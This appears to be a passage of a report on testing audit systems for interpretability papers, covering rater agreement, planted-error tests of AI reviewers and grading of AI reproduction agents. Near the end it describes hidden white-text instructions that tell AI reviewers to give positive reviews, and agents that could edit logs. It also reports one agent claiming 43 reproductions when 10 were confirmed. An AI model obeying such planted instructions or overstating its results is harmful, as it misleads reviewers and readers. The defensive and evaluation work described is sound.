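The guideline should also give its reason, so that auditors can handle cases it doesn't cover. The logit difference rises only when an answer gains on its rival, whereas the probability or logit of that answer alone can rise without such a gain. The choice of metric affected the results of Zhang and Nanda's tests of factual recall, where probability gave more weight to the end of the subject's name than the logit difference did.

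Some of the wording is meant to keep papers from failing unfairly. An outsider might not recognise the score in *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, as a logit difference, because the researchers calibrated it to keep its size between 0 and 1. A paper also should not fail for reporting probabilities as well as logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both because they complement each other. For example, probabilities help show whether a change is specific to the answers of interest or affects the whole vocabulary.

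The instruction about average probabilities covers a less obvious problem, which is that average probability and average logit difference can move in opposite directions. With only two possible answers, the two measures always move in the same direction on a single prompt. But suppose a patch raises the logit difference from 0 to 1 on one prompt and lowers it from 5 to 3 on another. The average logit difference falls by 0.5. The probability of the first answer rises from 0.50 to 0.73 on the first prompt and falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 on the second, so the average probability rises by almost 0.10. A specialist would have to decide which average suits the claim.

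A fail means that the published results don't support the claim, which may still be true. Before recording a fail, the auditor should ask the authors whether they can supply the missing comparison. Nobody has tried this wording on real papers, and two auditors could still disagree about whether a phrase like "detects urgent cases" is about a choice between labels.

### Whether written instructions help

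The best evidence on this question comes from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, uses a tool called RoB 2 to rate the risk of bias in clinical trials. Raters answer questions about five areas, such as randomisation and missing data, and rate the risk as "low", "some concerns" or "high".

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters independently assessed 70 trials. Their overall agreement, measured with multi-rater kappa, was only 0.16. Agreement was 0.45 on randomisation but 0.04 on one version of the questions about departures from the planned treatment. According to *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, an early report on the study, the raters had medium to high expertise and were advised to follow the official guidance,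 but they did not practise together first. They attributed their difficulties partly to not knowing enough about the trials' subject matter.

A later study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), tested more specific instructions. Four raters assessed trials for a review of cannabis as a treatment for multiple sclerosis. After rating five trials, they wrote a guide to answering RoB 2's questions for this disease and treatment. They then used it to re-rate those five trials and rate 11 more.

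| Instructions | Trials | Overall kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance only (2020 study) | 70 | 0.16 |
| Before the specific instructions (2022 study) | First 5 | −0.15 |
| After the specific instructions (2022 study) | The same 5 | 0.11 |
| After the specific instructions (2022 study) | Another 11 | 0.42 |

A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict. The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The only comparison on the same trials covers five that the raters had already worked through, and agreement on those was still poor afterwards. The other 11 trials may have been easier, and the raters had more practice by then. No group practised without the document.

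The practice round and the document took about 40 hours. The average time per trial then fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes. If the instructions caused the whole reduction and the 40 hours are the team's total, four raters would save that much time after about five trials. Auditors could use the same guideline for many audits of a common method like patching, so the time spent preparing it is reasonable.

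Da Costa and colleagues ran a very small randomised test of training. Four doctoral students with no experience of rating bias assessed 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain, using the older version of Cochrane's tool. All four attended a one-hour lecture. Two then received only general reading material, while the other two received detailed rules for this kind of trial, ten practice papers and feedback from an expert. The full training took about eight hours.

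| Agreement, as a range of kappas across the items | General reading | Detailed rules and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| With two experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The trained students agreed better with the experts on all six items, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. With two students per group, we can't separate the effect of training from differences in ability, or the effect of the written rules from that of practice and feedback.

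Their results also show why consistency is not enough. The trained students agreed with each other perfectly on whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received which treatment, but their kappa with the experts was 0.41, so the experts often rejected the answers the students agreed on. One of the experts had also trained the students, and both experts used the same written rules. Even agreement with the experts therefore partly measures how well the students learned one team's approach.

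*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) is a larger study that compared novices with ordinary peer reviewers. The novices were 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial, and each checked one manuscript. An online tool split eight important parts of the CONSORT checklist into specific points and trained the novices to use them. The novices caught 86% of the incompletely reported parts, while the journals' own reviewers had caught 20%. But the novices also wrongly flagged 39% of the completely reported parts, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

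The first measure favours the novices, because nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to check every item. The false alarms may have come from a difference in thresholds. The novices had to flag a part if even one point was missing, but the experts who determined the correct answers flagged it only if the omission would really hinder someone reviewing the evidence. The experts used their knowledge of which omissions are harmless, and the tool had no rule for identifying those.

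Giving reviewers only a list seems to achieve little. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals emailed some reviewers ten items to check, each with a brief description. In 243 published reports of trial results, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. In 178 published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

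*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) compared adding a statistical reviewer with suggesting a checklist to the usual reviewers. On a quality scale from 36 to 180, adding the statistical reviewer improved papers by 5.5 points, while suggesting the checklist improved them by 0.9, which was not statistically significant. Both studies measured the papers after revision, so some reviewers may have noticed problems that the authors didn't fix.

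There is less evidence on language models. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* found limited agreement between ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane's authors when both applied RoB 2. Human raters also disagree with one another, so we can't assume the model was wrong each time they disagreed. Current models are also much more capable. The study suggests that making RoB 2 easier to use might help models as well as people. Nobody seems to have tested this for interpretability guidelines.

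### What to leave to specialists

Written guidelines can't cover a method that their writers have never seen. For example, the rules for patching would not help an outsider judge the first paper on natural-language autoencoders. A general requirement such as a null baseline still applies, but someone has to work out which baseline could expose a false result. Working that out for the coset explanation took knowledge of group theory.

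Outsiders will also struggle to judge how important a flaw is. If two papers fail the metric guideline for the same reason, one in its main experiment and the other in a minor one, an outsider could probably tell which failure matters more. A harder case is a paper that uses the wrong metric in its main patching experiment but also reports that changing the component directly made the model switch labels. A specialist would have to decide whether the second experiment is strong enough to support the claim by itself.

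Writing the guidelines also takes specialists. Da Costa and colleagues stress that instructions should come from people with experience in the area of research, who know its usual problems and ways around them. The 2022 study *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2* likewise concluded, after its first five trials, that using the tool takes a sound background in epidemiology and statistics as well as knowledge of the subject.

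Chauvin and colleagues propose that early-career reviewers check the reporting while experienced reviewers concentrate on questions that need their expertise. In an interpretability audit, outsiders or language models could find each claim, identify the metric, note missing materials and give the straightforward verdicts. Specialists would handle unfamiliar methods, every "cannot tell" verdict, and any failure that threatens a paper's central claim.

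Specialists should also check some of the passes, because otherwise nobody would notice when an outsider passes a bad paper. Suppose outsiders check 100 items, 40 of which are faulty, and are as accurate as Chauvin and colleagues' novices. They would flag about 34 of the faulty items and 23 of the sound ones. If specialists reviewed only those 57, they would miss the 6 faulty items among the 43 that passed. They would still be reviewing more than half of the items, although they could start from the passage and the reason the outsider recorded.

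Specialists can disagree too, as the experienced raters in the 2020 study did, so it would be safer to have two of them independently review any failure that would overturn a paper's main claim. If outsiders keep asking the same question, the specialists can add the answer to the guideline.

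## How to test an audit system before relying on it

An audit system consists of a rubric, the people or models who apply it, and the rules that turn their answers into verdicts. Changing any of these can change the results. The novices to whom Chauvin and colleagues gave a detailed tool, for example, caught more omissions than ordinary reviewers but also raised more false alarms. A trial therefore has to test the complete system, and it should answer five questions:

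1. Does the audit find real faults? The measure is *sensitivity*, the share of faulty studies that it flags.
2. Does it spare sound studies? The measure is *specificity*, the share of sound studies that it passes.
3. Does it give the same verdict twice, whether from two auditors or from two runs of one model?
4. Does it work on papers that its developers did not use when they wrote the rubric?
5. Do its verdicts predict which findings replicate?

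Developers often report how well their system agrees with experts, as Bai and colleagues did for MechEvalAgent. High agreement suggests that an audit finds faults and approves sound studies, but only if the experts' verdicts are right. An expert and an audit also agree when both miss the same fault. For example, an audit that approved the coset paper would have agreed with the reviewers who accepted it.

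### When experts supply the answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI agent that explains circuits. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a known circuit, ran experiments such as activation patching to work out what each one does, and then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 compared the results with the published explanations of six circuits. The agent's explanations were fairly close to the published ones but did not consistently match them. A simpler system, which got a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step, did about as well. The evaluation compared only final answers, so it gave the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

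Some of the mismatches were probably not the agent's fault. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that gave a different label would have lost marks, even though it might have been more accurate than the answer key.

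Matches with the published explanation are also hard to interpret, because Claude may have remembered or guessed it. When the team asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader of its output could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess much of the published explanation from the task alone.

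To test how much the systems relied on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. A model that relied only on its memory of the paper would have stayed just as accurate, so memory can't fully explain the systems' accuracy. The steady accuracy at lower levels of noise is ambiguous, because the model may have filled the gaps from memory or may still have detected the real pattern.

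Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what information it passes on. The average of the two changes in output is the distance between the heads. A grouping is good if heads are close to the others in their group and far from the rest. For each head, the *silhouette score* is

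s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, random groupings averaged −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and the published grouping scored 0.21. The scores don't always separate good groupings from bad ones this clearly. For a circuit that names the colours of objects, the published grouping scored 0.02 and the agent's groupings averaged 0.01. In Pythia-160M's version of the name circuit, groupings with higher scores were no closer to the published one.

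The test also covers only the grouping, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change the score. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and it would suit an auditor who wants to check a claim that certain heads share a function.

### Planting errors for human reviewers

An examiner can also avoid depending on expert opinion by planting faults in a paper. The examiner alters the paper, gives it to auditors who don't know what has changed, and counts how many of the changes they find. Medical journals have tried this with human reviewers. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied commented on about two of the eight on average.

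Ten years later, Schroter and colleagues ran a similar but larger study. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they asked 607 reviewers to assess three published trials after removing the authors' names and adding nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that 418 to 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, or at most a third.

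These figures show that acceptance by reviewers is a poor standard for judging an audit system's answers. They don't show that a human auditor would miss two-thirds of the errors, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop looking, while an auditor has to work through every criterion.

An examiner testing a language model should choose papers published after the model's training data ends, so that the model is unlikely to have seen them. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a study in which researchers planted ten errors in each of five manuscripts, partly by deliberately breaking reporting guidelines such as CONSORT. They chose papers from 2004 to 2007 because young doctors were unlikely to have read them.

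### Planting errors for language models

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, followed that rule. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with one error of each type where possible, and kept one unaltered copy to measure false alarms. The next table gives the share of errors that three models found when given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions.

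| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

This is some of the best evidence that written instructions help a language model, although longer instructions are not always better. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. The results also vary so much between models that testing one reveals little about another. Two smaller open models built for reviewing papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

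A model may not use a tool it is given. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could download papers but never did, and with detailed instructions it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to read the cited papers, and it found 46.7%. If a criterion depends on rerunning an experiment on a random network, the audit system should require that run.

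For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. This false-alarm rate is a share of comments, whereas specificity is measured per paper. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. If those three were about different papers, a fifth of the papers received a false accusation. Most of the other comments were presumably about real problems, so the unaltered papers were not the sound papers needed to measure specificity.

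The share of comments that are false can also rise while the number of false comments falls. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5's false comments on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total comments fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Language models made most of these judgements, and a person checked the detection verdicts for only one paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded missing controls from their test because the correct answer is hard to establish. This is a serious gap for interpretability, since the main weakness of the coset study was a missing null baseline. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) came closer to testing for missing controls. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first version was too easy for the models. To make the test harder, he had to delete information, such as the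 sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

The best system found 71 of the 100 errors Litvak planted, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, so combining models helps. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure. The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many of the other comments were right. He also didn't check all the planted errors by hand.

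Models do much better on narrower tasks. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, five recent models each caught at least 96.7% of planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct results. However, most of the errors were large, and 4% of the 150 correct calculations is only six, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8.5%.

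Nobody appears to have published a test that plants errors in an interpretability study to see whether an audit finds them. An examiner could begin with copies of a patching study that specialists have already checked closely. The examiner would replace the logit difference with the probability of one answer throughout the text, code and plots of one copy, remove the null baseline from another, and change the code in a third to use only the first 20 examples while the paper still described the full dataset. The errors should threaten the main claim, like those in *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 paper-error pairs for testing language models.

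The examiner should also make some harmless changes to a report, such as replacing "logit difference" with the equivalent "log of the ratio of the two probabilities". An auditor who fails the report because of such a change is reacting to the wording. Compiled models allow another kind of test because the examiner knows their correct circuits. The examiner can write one report that describes the circuit accurately and another that leaves out a necessary component.

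Planted faults may differ from the faults researchers make by accident. Litvak considers this the main limitation of his test, because nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. A trial should therefore include some papers whose faults other researchers discovered later, even though a language model may have been trained on the criticism.

### RECLAIM and its F1 score

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. They built an AI auditor to grade the attempts and took precautions that are just as useful for auditing published studies. They decided in advance which result the agent had to reproduce from each paper and how closely it had to match. They also kept a development set of 14 papers separate from the 100 test papers.

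Salunkhe and colleagues froze the rubric before grading began, but it turned out to be inconsistent. An attempt that printed a number with no record of running the experiment could get 0 or 1, depending on which part of the rubric the auditor applied. They reported the inconsistency and published the rubric as they had used it, because correcting it halfway through would have meant grading some attempts by different rules.

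The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, read the logs and gave each attempt a score from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. Ordinary code then enforced some limits, because a language model may overlook a rule or generate reasons not to apply it. If the auditor recorded a serious violation, such as a result copied from the paper, the code set the score to 0. If the auditor gave a score of 6 or more but also reported no evidence that the experiment had run, the code reduced the score to 1.

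Three people then graded all 396 attempts that had started, one person per attempt. They used the same rubric and did not know the auditor's scores. Measured against the human grades, the auditor's F1 score for the verdict "reproduced" was 0.82.

An F1 score combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts that the human grader shared. *Recall* is the share of the human graders' "reproduced" verdicts that the auditor shared. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is the same as

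F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of attempts that both the auditor and the human counted as reproduced, FP is the number that only the auditor counted as reproduced, and FN is the number that only the human counted as reproduced.

Salunkhe and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, and auditors that differ greatly on both can have the same F1. Each row in this table is consistent with an F1 of 0.82 and with the 73 attempts the auditor counted as reproduced.

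| Possible auditor | Both | Only the auditor | Only the human | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally in both directions | 60 | 13 | 13 | 82% | 82% |
| Too generous | 51 | 22 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Too strict | 73 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 70% |

Researchers building on the reproduced results would worry about the generous auditor, while an author whose result was being audited would worry about the strict one. F1 also ignores the attempts that both the auditor and the humans counted as failures. If the first row were correct, an auditor that rejected everything would agree with the humans on 82% of the attempts and have an F1 of 0. The people running a trial should therefore publish all four counts.

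Only one person graded each attempt in RECLAIM's test, so the test can't measure how often two people would agree. The test of MechEvalAgent has the same problem. RECLAIM's auditor also had detailed logs of each attempt, which published studies rarely provide.

### What the error rates mean for 100 papers

Suppose an audit has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8, and 30 of 100 papers are faulty.

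| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound papers | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The audit flags 38 papers, 14 of them wrongly. Of the 62 papers it passes, 6 are faulty, so a reader who trusts only those papers reduces the risk of relying on a faulty one from 30% to about 10%. The audit is useful for that purpose, but publishing the 38 flagged papers as a list of bad papers would be unfair, because more than a third of them are sound.

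The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 5 of the 100 papers were faulty, the same audit would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. A system that did well on a test set full of planted errors could therefore do badly on ordinary papers, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

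Long rubrics add another problem. If a rubric has ten independent items and each wrongly fails 5% of sound papers, the chance that a sound paper fails at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Suppose an audit fails a paper if any single item fails it, and each item independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound paper. With 23 items, the maximum in MechEvalAgent's checklist, the audit would wrongly fail about 69% of sound papers. The real figure would probably be lower because the items overlap. Keeping the total at 5% with ten independent items would require each to wrongly fail no more than about 0.5% of sound papers. It is more realistic to let most items produce a comment and to fail a paper only when a fault undermines its central claim.

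A small trial can't measure an audit's sensitivity and specificity precisely. If the audit catches 24 of 30 faulty papers and passes 56 of 70 sound ones, the 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 92% for sensitivity and 69% to 89% for specificity. At the low end of both, it would miss about 12 of every 30 faulty papers and wrongly flag about 22 of every 70 sound ones.

### Whether verdicts predict replication

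A good audit should help readers predict the result when another team tests the claim. Nobody appears to have checked whether audits of interpretability papers do this. To check, auditors would record their verdicts and keep them secret from the replicators, who would then repeat the central experiments of papers that had passed and papers that had failed. If they repeated only experiments from papers that had failed, nobody would know whether the papers that passed would have done better.

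The comparison also needs a baseline. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced the reported results of 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. If interpretability papers replicated at the same rate, an audit that passed every paper would be right 64% of the time.

Even a large difference in replication rates might not be conclusive. Suppose 15 of the 20 papers that passed the audit replicate (75%), compared with 8 of the 20 that failed it (40%). Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.054. The result would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level, even after 40 replications, each possibly costing thousands of dollars.

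AI agents could make this cheaper, since the attempts in RECLAIM cost an average of $12.21 each. But the best agent reproduced only 41% of the papers whose code, data and trained models were all available. In 76 attempts, the agents ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to agent error and how much to random variation or different hardware, so a failed attempt by agents like these is weak evidence against a paper. Stronger models may do better, as the test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini as agents because of their cost.

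A result can also replicate when the explanation for it is false, as the coset case showed. The replicators should therefore add an experiment that could distinguish the paper's explanation from a rival. The trial should report separately how well the verdicts predicted the result of this added experiment.

### Authors who write for the auditor

Once audit results affect careers, authors will learn what scores well. They might add a paragraph of standard assumptions or mention a null baseline they barely ran. Zubeldia and colleagues list gaming known weaknesses among the risks of using AI reviewers widely, but they did not test for it.

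A trial could test whether rewording alone is enough to get a paper through the audit. The examiner takes papers that failed and asks someone to rewrite them so that they pass, without running any new experiments. If the new version only narrows a claim to what the experiments tested, the change of verdict is legitimate and the audit has improved the paper. But if new wording is enough to pass a criterion that requires an experiment, auditors need to check the code or results as well.

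Authors can also hide instructions to AI reviewers in a paper, for example in white text on a white background. Journalists found such instructions in preprints in 2025. Human readers don't see them, but a model that receives the extracted text may read an order to give a positive review. Authors can hide instructions in code comments, documentation and saved logs too, where an auditor that opens the repository may read them.

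To test whether hidden instructions can sway the auditor, the examiner can give it two copies of the same faulty paper, one with a hidden instruction, and compare the verdicts. A simple defence is to compare the text extracted from the file with the text visible on the page, and have a person review any difference. The system should also treat everything in the paper and repository as evidence to assess, never as instructions. Salunkhe and colleagues told their auditor to treat an agent's report as unverified claims. One model claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its attempts.

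As they disclose, the agents in their system could still edit the logs that the auditor used as evidence, and nothing would have detected a change. The problem is harder for published studies, because the authors produce all the logs themselves. Rerunning a randomly chosen part of the experiment would give some protection, especially if the authors can't predict which part.

It helps if the examiner keeps the altered test papers private and replaces them regularly. The rubric should be public, because authors need to see the criteria to follow them and to contest a verdict. Litvak published his test set knowing that this would end its usefulness, because he thought it would be easy to find ten new papers and repeat the exercise.

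### A trial in stages

No interpretability audit has yet gone through a complete trial. One that answered all five questions could proceed as follows.

1. **Develop.** The team writes the rubric and tries it on a first set of papers, changing it as often as necessary. Good results on these papers don't count as evidence, because the team has fitted the rubric to them.
2. **Freeze.** The team fixes the rubric, the instructions, the model version and the scoring code. It also writes down what will count as a faulty paper and which error rates would be acceptable.
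3. **Test.** Auditors assess new papers, some with planted faults, some with real ones and some that specialists consider sound. At least two auditors assess each paper independently. If the auditor is a model, it assesses each paper several times.
4. **Let authors reply.** Authors see each verdict and the evidence for it before publication. Specialists who were not involved in the audit decide the disputes. Few authors will complain about an undeserved pass, so specialists also check a random sample of passes.
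5. **Revise.** The team corrects the rubric and publishes the changes with reasons. The papers from the test now belong to the development set, since the team has learned from them.
6. **Version and retest.** The revised system gets a new version number and a new set of papers. Earlier verdicts keep the number of the version that produced them.
7. **Widen use.** The system moves to a use with higher stakes only after it has met the targets for that use.

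Retesting is especially important for audits by language models. Litvak notes that several of the model names in his test refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, and that the commercial reviewing tools don't show their version. An audit could therefore change suddenly without anyone editing the rubric. Reassessing a small set of private papers every month would help detect this.

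### How much evidence each use needs

The evidence that an audit system works should be stronger where its mistakes do more harm. A wrong comment on a private draft wastes a few minutes of the author's time, but an author who publicly fails an audit may lose a job. There are no agreed requirements, but the following would be reasonable.

| Use of the audit | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Authors check their own drafts | The audit finds a useful share of planted faults, and authors consider most of its comments worth reading |
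| Reviewers use it to decide where to look | Tests on new papers give sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, including missing controls |
| Auditors publish verdicts on named papers | Independent auditors usually agree, few sound papers fail, specialists confirm every failure, and authors can reply |
| Journals, funders or regulators base decisions on it | Verdicts have predicted replications, attempts to game the audit have mostly failed, and there is an appeals process |

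MechEvalAgent's results probably justify using it to check drafts. They don't yet justify using it to tell reviewers which parts of a paper they can skip, because nobody has measured how often it misses each kind of fault in papers whose faults are already known. Even less evidence supports using human auditors with written guidelines in interpretability.

A system also loses its place in the table if its provider replaces the model or researchers start using a method that the rubric doesn't cover, because the earlier trial results no longer apply. Until it is retested, the system should go back to a use where a mistake would do little harm.
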